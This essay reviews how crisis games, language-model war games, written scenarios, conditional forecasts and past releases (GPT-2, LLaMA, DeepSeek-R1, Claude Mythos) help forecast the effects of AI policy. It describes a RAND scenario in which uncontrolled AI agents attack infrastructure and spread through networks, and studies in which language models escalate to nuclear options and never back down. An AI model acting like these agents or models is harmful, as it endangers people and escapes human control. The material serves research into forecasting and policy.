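The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in turn 2, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. In every run, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to quickly deter China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI acting alone, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

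Blame was prominent partly because the organisers withheld the culprit's identity and made this uncertainty one of the main problems of turn 1. The wide differences between the responses are more informative. To predict how a government will react to an AI incident, a forecaster should first ask whom it is likely to blame, rightly or wrongly. The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

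Players recognised that their emergency measures would have significant secondary effects on the economy and society, but were unsure what these would be and asked for more analysis. This suggests that such a game is better at showing where second-order effects need forecasting than at forecasting them.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI. The players' wish for ways to counterattack a rogue AI, or to understand its psychology, follows from that choice and is little evidence of how likely a loss of control is. The mix of players also varied between runs. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere and 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The disagreement over blame appeared in all four runs, so it doesn't seem to depend on this mix. Only two groups chose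 to discuss how the public would react.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about biological weapons, played by 119 people. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design, which causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They also disagreed about marginal risk, in this case whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That is sensible while the other questions are unsettled, because surveillance helps against an outbreak whatever part AI played in it.

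The Two Moonshots scenario shows most clearly how much the choice of players matters. In this scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), US officials first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A US company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support.

Over six runs, players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up US development or hindering China's. Those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the US lead in return for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on how they defined AGI and whether they thought the first country to build it would keep a lasting advantage. An organiser could therefore shift the balance of recommendations considerably by choosing different players. Knowing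 what a real government's senior officials already believe about these questions would be more useful for predicting its decision than knowing what the average player recommended.

### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, people also play the rivals, unlike in the RAND exercises. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed it to explore possible futures and teach people about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that three of them facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024.

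Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the possible advances in AI. It may keep either choice secret. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out what happens, using dice and each team's budget and scores for military, cyber and soft power.

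Teams race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team builds it, another dice roll determines whether the system is safe.

The facilitators report that companies almost always raced one another when research was public. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. Spying was widespread, and theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Blocs usually formed along national lines. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories. Chip supply disruptions slowed AI development but didn't stop it. No team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered almost every deploying team the choice.

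In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. These attacks were responses to a release that hadn't happened yet. A forecaster who starts counting effects on the day of a release would miss a similar attack in the real world.

Several of the patterns may come from the game itself. The table lists these patterns with the features of the rules or players that could have produced them.

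| Reported pattern | What could have produced it |
|---|---|
| Governments react slowly to AI | The designers had companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the United States does | The US team had to pass extra checks, which stood for opposition from Congress or the courts |
| US strategy is less consistent than China's | The US team faced an election every two turns |
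| Teams break agreements on AI | The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it wanted to cheat |
| Chinese companies work closely with their government | Mostly European and American players acted out their own idea of China |

These patterns may still be right, because real US presidents face elections and real companies challenge the government in court. But the designers already believed these things when they wrote the rules, so seeing them in play adds little evidence. Behaviour that the rules did not require is more interesting. For example, the players of China's government and its technology company often spent most of their turns planning together, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams.

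Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in a record of events after only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied heavily on memory for the rest. Players tended to be young, educated and well-off, and many already worked on AI or were training to. Of the 35 games with a listed country, 21 took place in Britain and none in China. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know a lot about AI risk.

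The game's designers also admit that it gives little room to start-ups and companies that publish open models. These companies matter a great deal here because they often provide the substitute when a government restricts a hosted model. In early versions, the designers added teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it directly, and found that these teams seldom changed the outcome. That finding may hold for a race to build the most powerful system, but it is less convincing for a restriction, where customers who leave and third countries that build their own models could greatly affect the outcome.

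### Games played by language models

Gathering people for a game takes a lot of work, so some researchers have language models play instead. A model can go through the same crisis hundreds of times, but a forecaster needs to know whether it behaves like the people it represents.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models made decisions for fictional countries. All five escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025.

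Some of this aggression depends on how researchers set up the model. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model playing all eight countries. When they lowered the model's temperature (a setting that controls how random its output is) from 1 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell by 48 per cent. When they instead told the model to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the score fell by 57 per cent.

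Elbaum and Panter consider this good news for governments that want advice from language models. It is less welcome for forecasters, because the experiment gives no way to tell which software setting best matches a real country's willingness to fight.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three more capable models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model gave in or withdrew. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.

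Deadlines also changed the results. Against other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of its games with one. Payne concludes that such simulations are a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

A forecast from a single run of a single model is very weak evidence, because answers vary between runs and between models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models questions based on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked each question five times, with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the questions. The share of answers that selected a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model.

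Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. This could reflect a reasonable view of North Korea or a stereotype, and Jensen and colleagues can't tell which because their questions have no correct answers.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with MBA students who had played the same four crises. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, when players had seen the results of the first, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The models therefore matched the students little or no better than chance when responding to earlier moves, which is where second-order effects arise.

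Part of the fall in agreement may be because a scenario about a wildfire, where agreement was highest, had only one round. Its absence would have lowered the second-round figures. The students' choices are also only a stand-in for those of real governments and, unlike in Green's experiments, there were no known outcomes to check them against.

Experts have judged one model's performance more directly. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and military representatives from NATO countries played their own side, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, under military escort. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia assessed the model's behaviour in writing.

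They found its moves coherent and often recognisably Russian. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This divided the attachés between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who urged restraint.

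The reviewers also thought the model was too rational and predictable. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons or acted disproportionately. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation. Because this model was cautious and Payne's models would not back down, it would be rash to infer from either game how aggressive language models are in general.

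Some participants felt that the model kept up its pressure whatever NATO did. This would be a serious fault in a tool for anticipating second-order effects, which should show how the other side's behaviour changes in response to one's own. The instructions adjusted the model's priorities in response to NATO's actions, but only in small steps.

ChatGPT 4.0 was already old at the time, and current models would probably make fewer factual mistakes. But greater ability doesn't necessarily make a model behave more like a particular government. Researchers could test this by repeating Green's experiments with models in the roles. They would have to use conflicts that ended after the models' training, because a model might otherwise recognise the case and remember the outcome.

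### What repeated runs can correct

The result of one game depends on who took part, who spoke first and sometimes on dice rolls. Repeating the game with new players reduces the effect of chance and shows roughly how common a response is. After one run of Robot Insurgency, for instance, the analysts could not have known that every group would argue about blame but only half would discuss the public's reaction.

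But repeating a game doesn't correct biases that every run shares. If every group gets the same scenario, all the runs will reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote it. If the organisers keep inviting people from the same circles, more runs make the result more precise but not more representative. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising have both problems, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that other teams develop their own games so that researchers can compare the results.

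Organisers can learn more by changing one feature at a time. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Tantalus, a game its designers use to study deterrence in cyberspace, collecting data from many human players. The European exercises could similarly give half the sessions an open-weight rival as capable as FlowGPT and the other half a rival six months behind. If ministers restricted FlowGPT only in the second version, the organisers would have evidence that the size of the gap affected the decision.

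Smith and colleagues at RAND have so far adjusted their scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. This helps to find neglected effects but makes the runs harder to compare. They suggest future runs in which the players can quickly identify the attacker. Comparing those with the original runs would show how much this ability changes the government's response.

Using these games for prediction would also require comparing the players' decisions with real ones. An organiser could run a game before an announced release, or before a new restriction takes effect. Several groups would play independently, with people acting as rival developers, customers and foreign governments as well as ministers. The organiser would record their decisions before the real responses were known, then count how many matched, as Green did.

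## Written scenarios and conditional forecasts

A written scenario describes one way that events could unfold. Every crisis game starts from one, and its players then decide how each party responds. In scenario analysis, the writers must decide this themselves. Green and Armstrong found that people who only imagined themselves in another party's position forecast its decisions little better than chance, which gives some reason to doubt that scenario writers can do this well. Writers can still find effects that nobody else has considered. To estimate how likely those effects are, they need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens.

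### How to build scenarios

Authors usually begin by choosing drivers, the uncertain factors that could change the future most. They write several scenarios in which the drivers turn out differently and trace the chain of effects from each event. They also name early signs that would show which scenario is unfolding.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, developed scenarios for advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025 and has published an unusually full account of its method. It listed 25 drivers that could alter major decisions about policy, investment or research, then cut the list to nine by removing drivers that mainly act through the others or follow from them. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend on how much work AI can do by itself. The nine included whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether the United States leads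 China by less than a year, and whether powerful open-weight models are available.

The team treated each driver as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. They looked at the drivers in pairs and threes and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. They grouped the rest into about ten stories, drafted them year by year and revised them after comments from 20 experts. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers thought rival blocs might settle into a long stand-off, so the arms race scenario now has both endings.

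CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. In an ending called "Decentralised mayhem", a fictional US developer publishes an open-weight model with safeguards meant to survive tampering. A research group soon breaks them without making the model less capable. Criminals use uncensored copies to attack shops, logistics firms and local governments, and the public grows angry at the whole industry, including companies that kept their models closed. Governments ban the publication of large models, but too late to recall the copies. Closed-model companies then sell defensive AI to small firms that cannot do without it, an effect that a list of direct harms would probably have omitted.

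But the choice of drivers limits what the stories can contain. The only restriction on developers among CFG's nine drivers is a binding agreement between at least 20 countries or regions. A sudden order from one government to one company, like the US order of June 2026, has no driver of its own.

CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought such futures unlikely. That is reasonable for planning, but a reader who counted the scenarios might wrongly conclude that powerful open models nearly always lead to disaster. CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities and decided against it.

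Decision-makers can use a scenario by watching for early signs of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself. A useful sign has to come early enough for somebody to act on it. In "Decentralised mayhem", defenders would have a little time if they acted when researchers broke the safeguards, but the street protests would come too late.

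### The futures wheel

The futures wheel is a simpler way to trace effects. Jerome Glenn invented it in 1971 while a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education. A group writes a change in the middle of a page and its direct effects in a ring around it. The group then asks what each of those effects would cause, writes the answers in a second ring, and draws lines between causes and effects.

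Suppose the change is a government's suspension of a hosted model. The first ring might include "customers lose access" and "rivals see an opening". The first could lead to "customers learn to run open-weight models", which could lead to "the next suspension has less effect". A group that stopped at the first ring would miss that a government may weaken its power to suspend models by using it.

A futures wheel gives a near-certainty and a far-fetched idea the same space on the page. Readers who follow one line at a time can also easily overlook effects that strengthen or cancel each other. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in 1966, addresses both problems by having analysts estimate how each event would change the probability of every other event. This takes much more work, since ten events require 90 such judgements.

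### Stories written by a language model

A language model can write the same scenario with and without a rule. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) tried this with the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, which require labels on some AI-generated content. They had GPT-4 write short stories set in the United States in 2029, covering 50 kinds of harm that AI could do through the news media. The model then rewrote each story as if the rules were in force. After two of the researchers checked that the stories showed the intended harm, 117 pairs covering 39 kinds of harm remained.

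The researchers recruited 234 US residents, and six of them read each pair. Three saw the original first and three saw the rewritten version first. They rated both versions from 1 to 5 on four measures. The table shows the average ratings.

| Measure | Original story | Change with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| Number of people affected | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| How far the harm is specific to vulnerable groups | 3.06 | −0.13 |
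| Plausibility of the story | 3.94 | −0.03 |

The raters thought the rules made some harms less severe, including political harms and harms to workers. They saw no clear improvement in education, security or social cohesion.

These ratings record perceived effects, not actual ones. In one story, an AI news generator invents a scandal that drives a political candidate out of a race. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label and its readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. A policymaker would want to know whether real readers would do that, but GPT-4 wrote the story as if they would. A third version of each story, rewritten under an irrelevant law, would have helped show how much of the fall in severity came from the rewriting itself.

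The group has since extended the method. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), members of the public read the harm stories and suggested who should do what about them, which produced 228 distinct proposals. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched for good combinations of these proposals for three of the harms. There were too many stories for people to rate, so OpenAI's o3-mini rated their severity instead. On 18 test stories, its ratings matched people's average ratings fairly closely (correlation of 0.79).

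A search based only on harm selected 11 measures on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points. Giving cost equal weight reduced the selection to about three measures, and severity still fell by 1.67 points. The extra measures may add little, or the model may write a hopeful ending whenever it is given any remedy. A search for the highest scores will also tend to pick stories that scored well by luck. Barnett and colleagues recommend the method only for finding policies that deserve closer study. They also report that the individual raters in the 2024 data hardly agreed with one another, with an average reliability of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

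### Why detailed stories seem too likely

Researchers seldom check whether scenarios improve forecasts. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore new technologies. The number of such papers rose from about two a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024. Their five main purposes included learning what people value, provoking ethical reflection and anticipating threats, but not comparing scenarios with later events. For *My Future with My Chatbot*, a typical project of this kind, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) had 106 Americans write stories about the effects of chatbots. The stories show what people hope for and fear, but not how likely those outcomes are.

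Psychologists have found that detail can distort forecasts. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy, because two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. An added detail can make a story more convincing by supplying a reason for the outcome.

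Writing several scenarios does not solve the problem. Philip Tetlock found that when experts considered many detailed futures for a country, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. A sensible precaution is to estimate the probability of an outcome before anybody writes a story about it, and then to estimate the probability of each step in the story separately.

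### A worked chain of probabilities

The following example uses invented numbers. A government suspends a hosted model, and a team of analysts wants to know how likely it is that a cyberattack will close several hospitals within a year. One of them writes a story with three links. The team gives each link a probability on the assumption that the earlier links have happened:

1. Many of the model's users move to an open-weight model (0.6).
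2. Somebody publishes a version of that model without safeguards (0.5).
3. Criminals use this version to close the hospitals (0.4).

Each link seems plausible, but the probability of the whole path is only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, or about one in eight.

The story is not the only way to reach the outcome. Criminals might close the hospitals with a stolen password and no help from the open-weight model. Suppose the outcome has a 10 per cent chance if the path fails at any link. Its total probability is then

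0.12 + (0.88 × 0.10) = 0.208

The vivid story accounts for only slightly more than half of the risk of an attack, so someone who thinks only about that story could underestimate the total risk even while overestimating the chance of the story itself.

To work out how the suspension changes the risk, the team also has to estimate the risk if the government does nothing. Suppose it is 15 per cent, which is higher than the 10 per cent above because criminals could have used the hosted model. The suspension then adds 20.8 − 15 = 5.8 percentage points. Blaming it for the full 20.8 per cent would exaggerate its effect more than threefold. If the risk without the suspension were 25 per cent, the suspension would make hospitals safer by 4.2 percentage points, even with the same scenario and probabilities.

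Small errors in the links also matter because they compound. The table shows the effect of moving every link up or down by 0.1 while keeping the other numbers the same.

| Links | Path | Total risk | Change due to the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.154 | +0.4 points |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.208 | +5.8 points |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.289 | +13.9 points |

The team could hardly justify a choice between 0.5 and 0.6 for the first link, yet the top row gives almost no reason to oppose the suspension. The suspension would reduce the risk if the path's probability were below about 0.056.

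### Conditional forecasts about AI

Sarma and colleagues give the same reason for using conditional forecasts: officials who learn that an event has a 20 per cent chance still don't know whether their actions would change that chance. The forecasting site Metaculus therefore publishes some questions in pairs. One pair asked when AI would be able to develop AI software, depending on whether the United States restricted computing power before 2026. The 12 forecasters expected this in July 2028 with a restriction and in April 2027 without one. The restriction did not happen, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and nobody can check whether a restriction would have caused the 15-month delay.

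In another Metaculus pair, forecasters gave an AI treaty between the United States and China a 1 per cent chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5 per cent chance if it did not. The ban or sale went ahead and no treaty followed. That outcome is almost as consistent with a forecast of 5 per cent as with one of 1 per cent. Forecasters would need many resolved pairs to show that their conditional probabilities are accurate, and even these would not directly test the difference between the two branches.

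The difference between forecasts with and without a policy may not be the policy's effect. A US government that forces a Chinese company to sell TikTok is probably already on poor terms with China, so the forced sale may be a sign that a treaty is unlikely rather than the cause. Similarly, a government is more likely to restrict AI developers after an alarming incident, so harm could be higher in the futures with a restriction even if the restriction reduces it. A better question would describe a government with an order ready to sign and ask what happens if it does or doesn't sign.

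Forecasters can combine such questions with scenarios. At a 2023 workshop, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and ranked the developments that could lead to each. They then asked participants to forecast the effects of possible policies. Participants put the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51 or 68 per cent, depending on US hardware policy. On average, only five or six people answered each question, so the 17-point gap is a rough guess.

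Forecasts conditional on what AI can do have produced clearer results. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems.

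In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert expected a risk of 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4 per cent with a package of closed weights for leading models, protection against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and checks on people who order synthetic DNA. The lower figure covers the whole package, so it does not show the effect of closed weights alone.

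Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' conditional forecast therefore implied a fivefold increase in risk. Yet when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028 for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate was still 0.3 per cent. Differences between the two groups may explain the gap. The first group may also have pictured a far more advanced AI that could do much more than pass the test. A conditional forecast can become outdated when its condition is met sooner than the forecasters expected.

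Parry and colleagues could check some of their forecasts against a randomised trial in which 153 novices, some with access to language models and some without, had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of those with AI and 12 per cent of those without it to succeed. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists overestimated success the most. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of outbreak risk fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

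The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But the forecasters also said how they would respond to a new trial. If 25 per cent of people with AI and 5 per cent of those without it succeeded, their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent. This condition is particularly useful because researchers can test it by running the trial.

Once a restriction is in force, prediction markets can track its expected consequences. After the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the market probability that the company would be valued at $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90 to 76 per cent, then recovered to 83, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Traders gave the designation only a 28 per cent chance of lasting. An appeals court upheld it in September, but by November Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed only a 1.5 per cent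 chance that Anthropic would be worth less than $1.25 trillion when it went public. The traders were right to expect the company to withstand the designation, though it might have been worth even more without it.

Markets were less help in predicting when the government would reverse the order of June 2026. CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) records that three days after Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model, traders gave a 59.5 per cent chance that US customers would have it back by 22 June and a 78.5 per cent chance by 1 July. The model did not return by 22 June. Traders had become much more doubtful by 30 June, when they put the chance of a return by 3 July at about 24 per cent, but that figure rose to 99 per cent the next day (Orrery, 2026).

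The wording of a question can also exclude the event that matters. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) asked about controls on the development of leading AI models that would take effect by 31 July 2026. Only controls that applied broadly, rather than to a single country or entity, would count. The June order to Anthropic fell within the period but would not have counted, so a forecaster could have answered the question correctly without foreseeing the order.

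## What followed earlier AI releases

Forecasts about releases that went ahead are easier to check than forecasts about policies that no government adopted. People have publicly predicted the effects of several AI releases since 2019, and most of those predictions are now old enough to compare with events. The best-documented cases are famous and drew loud warnings, so they may make forecasters look more alarmist than a fair sample would. Changes that began before a release are also easy to mistake for its effects.

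### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then published the second version in May, the third in August and the full model in November, and looked for misuse between releases.

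OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and saw people discuss misusing GPT-2, but found no sign that they were building anything. Most of them seemed to understand little about the technology, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the attention the company was worried about. They acknowledge that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing in private.

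Five years later, Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the predictions in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later. The harm also seemed smaller than OpenAI had expected, partly because OpenAI had assumed that misusers would be as capable as itself. Most misusers started only once products such as ChatGPT made language models easy to use. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that a simple interface would let unskilled people do harm, though they could not predict when.

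Clark thinks the most disruptive use by 2024 was mass-producing low-grade text to make money online, a use OpenAI had left off its list. The people who do this don't necessarily intend any harm.

He also suspects that the slow release encouraged other developers to copy GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong. Some evidence supports this, since students at Brown University published a similar model partly to show that they could. But other developers imitated OpenAI's caution. A student in Munich decided not to publish his replica after talking to researchers, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their GROVER model in stages.

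A staged release could keep the technology scarce for a while, but copies would have appeared anyway. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculates that doing the same cost about $250 by 2024.

### LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them.

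Others immediately built on the weights. By the middle of March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had LLaMA running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had turned the smallest model into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. The team trained Alpaca on answers from one of OpenAI's hosted models, so OpenAI's product helped create a cheap alternative to itself.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Meta that people could use the leaked model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. These misuses were realistic, like those OpenAI had warned of in 2019, but the senators could not say how much LLaMA added to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues still found too little evidence to determine this.

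In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on a LLaMA model. Within days, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use its models. The timing suggests that Meta was responding to the report, although it may already have been planning the change.

Open weights were already spreading before the LLaMA leak. The research group EleutherAI and the BigScience project had both published large language models in 2022. Meta released LLaMA's successor in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, which suggests that the leak did not deter it. It is hard to tell from outside whether the leak also pushed Meta towards openness.

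### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Its hosted version cost less than 4 per cent as much per word of output as o1, OpenAI's comparable model. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17 per cent of its market value in a day. That was almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then.

Investors were in effect predicting that cheaper models would reduce the demand for chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted instead that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper. Nvidia's shares had passed their earlier peak by the summer, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Nadella's forecast has held up better, though many other things affect a share price.

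DeepSeek had described the cheaply trained model underlying R1 in December, and R1 had been public for a week before the crash. Investors sold when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart, so they seem to have reacted to the sudden attention as much as to new information. An analyst who checked the market the day after R1's release would have concluded that it had no effect.

Rivals' responses are harder to separate from their existing plans. OpenAI had already announced its new reasoning model, o3-mini, in December when it gave free users access on 31 January. That day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and the company published the open-weight gpt-oss models in August. The Chinese company Baidu is a clearer case. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued for closed models, but in February 2025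 Baidu said it would make its chatbot free and publish the weights of its next model.

Governments reacted mainly to the app. Italy's data protection authority blocked it within ten days of R1's release, and South Korea suspended new downloads in February. A forecaster could have expected this, since Italy had briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and many governments had banned Chinese-owned TikTok from official devices. The restrictions on the app addressed the risk of user data going to China but did not address the use of the downloaded weights.

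### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The first members included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed a head start.

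Some observers agreed. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from a US think tank, urged policymakers to treat the model as an urgent national security risk. But James Lewis, writing for CEPA, another think tank, called the threat overstated and suggested that Anthropic was using it for publicity. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer video had helped raise the alarm, later said there was a 50 per cent chance that people had overstated the model's abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

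Both sides were partly right, judging by *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI separated two skills that the debate often conflated, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (the code that makes use of the flaw).

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Some of the disagreement arose because several early comparisons had used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave to Glasswing members.

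The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142 per cent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing members up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, got only one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

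The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Companies would have needed to fix software faster within a year or so even if Anthropic had never built the model.

Banks and governments responded before anyone had measured the jump this carefully. Scientific American reports that German banks consulted the authorities and security experts. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote to ask the boards of every operator of critical information infrastructure to reassess their defences, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Most of these organisations could not test their systems with the model, so they had to act on what Anthropic and a few testers told them. Ministers in RAND's European exercises had faced the same difficulty.

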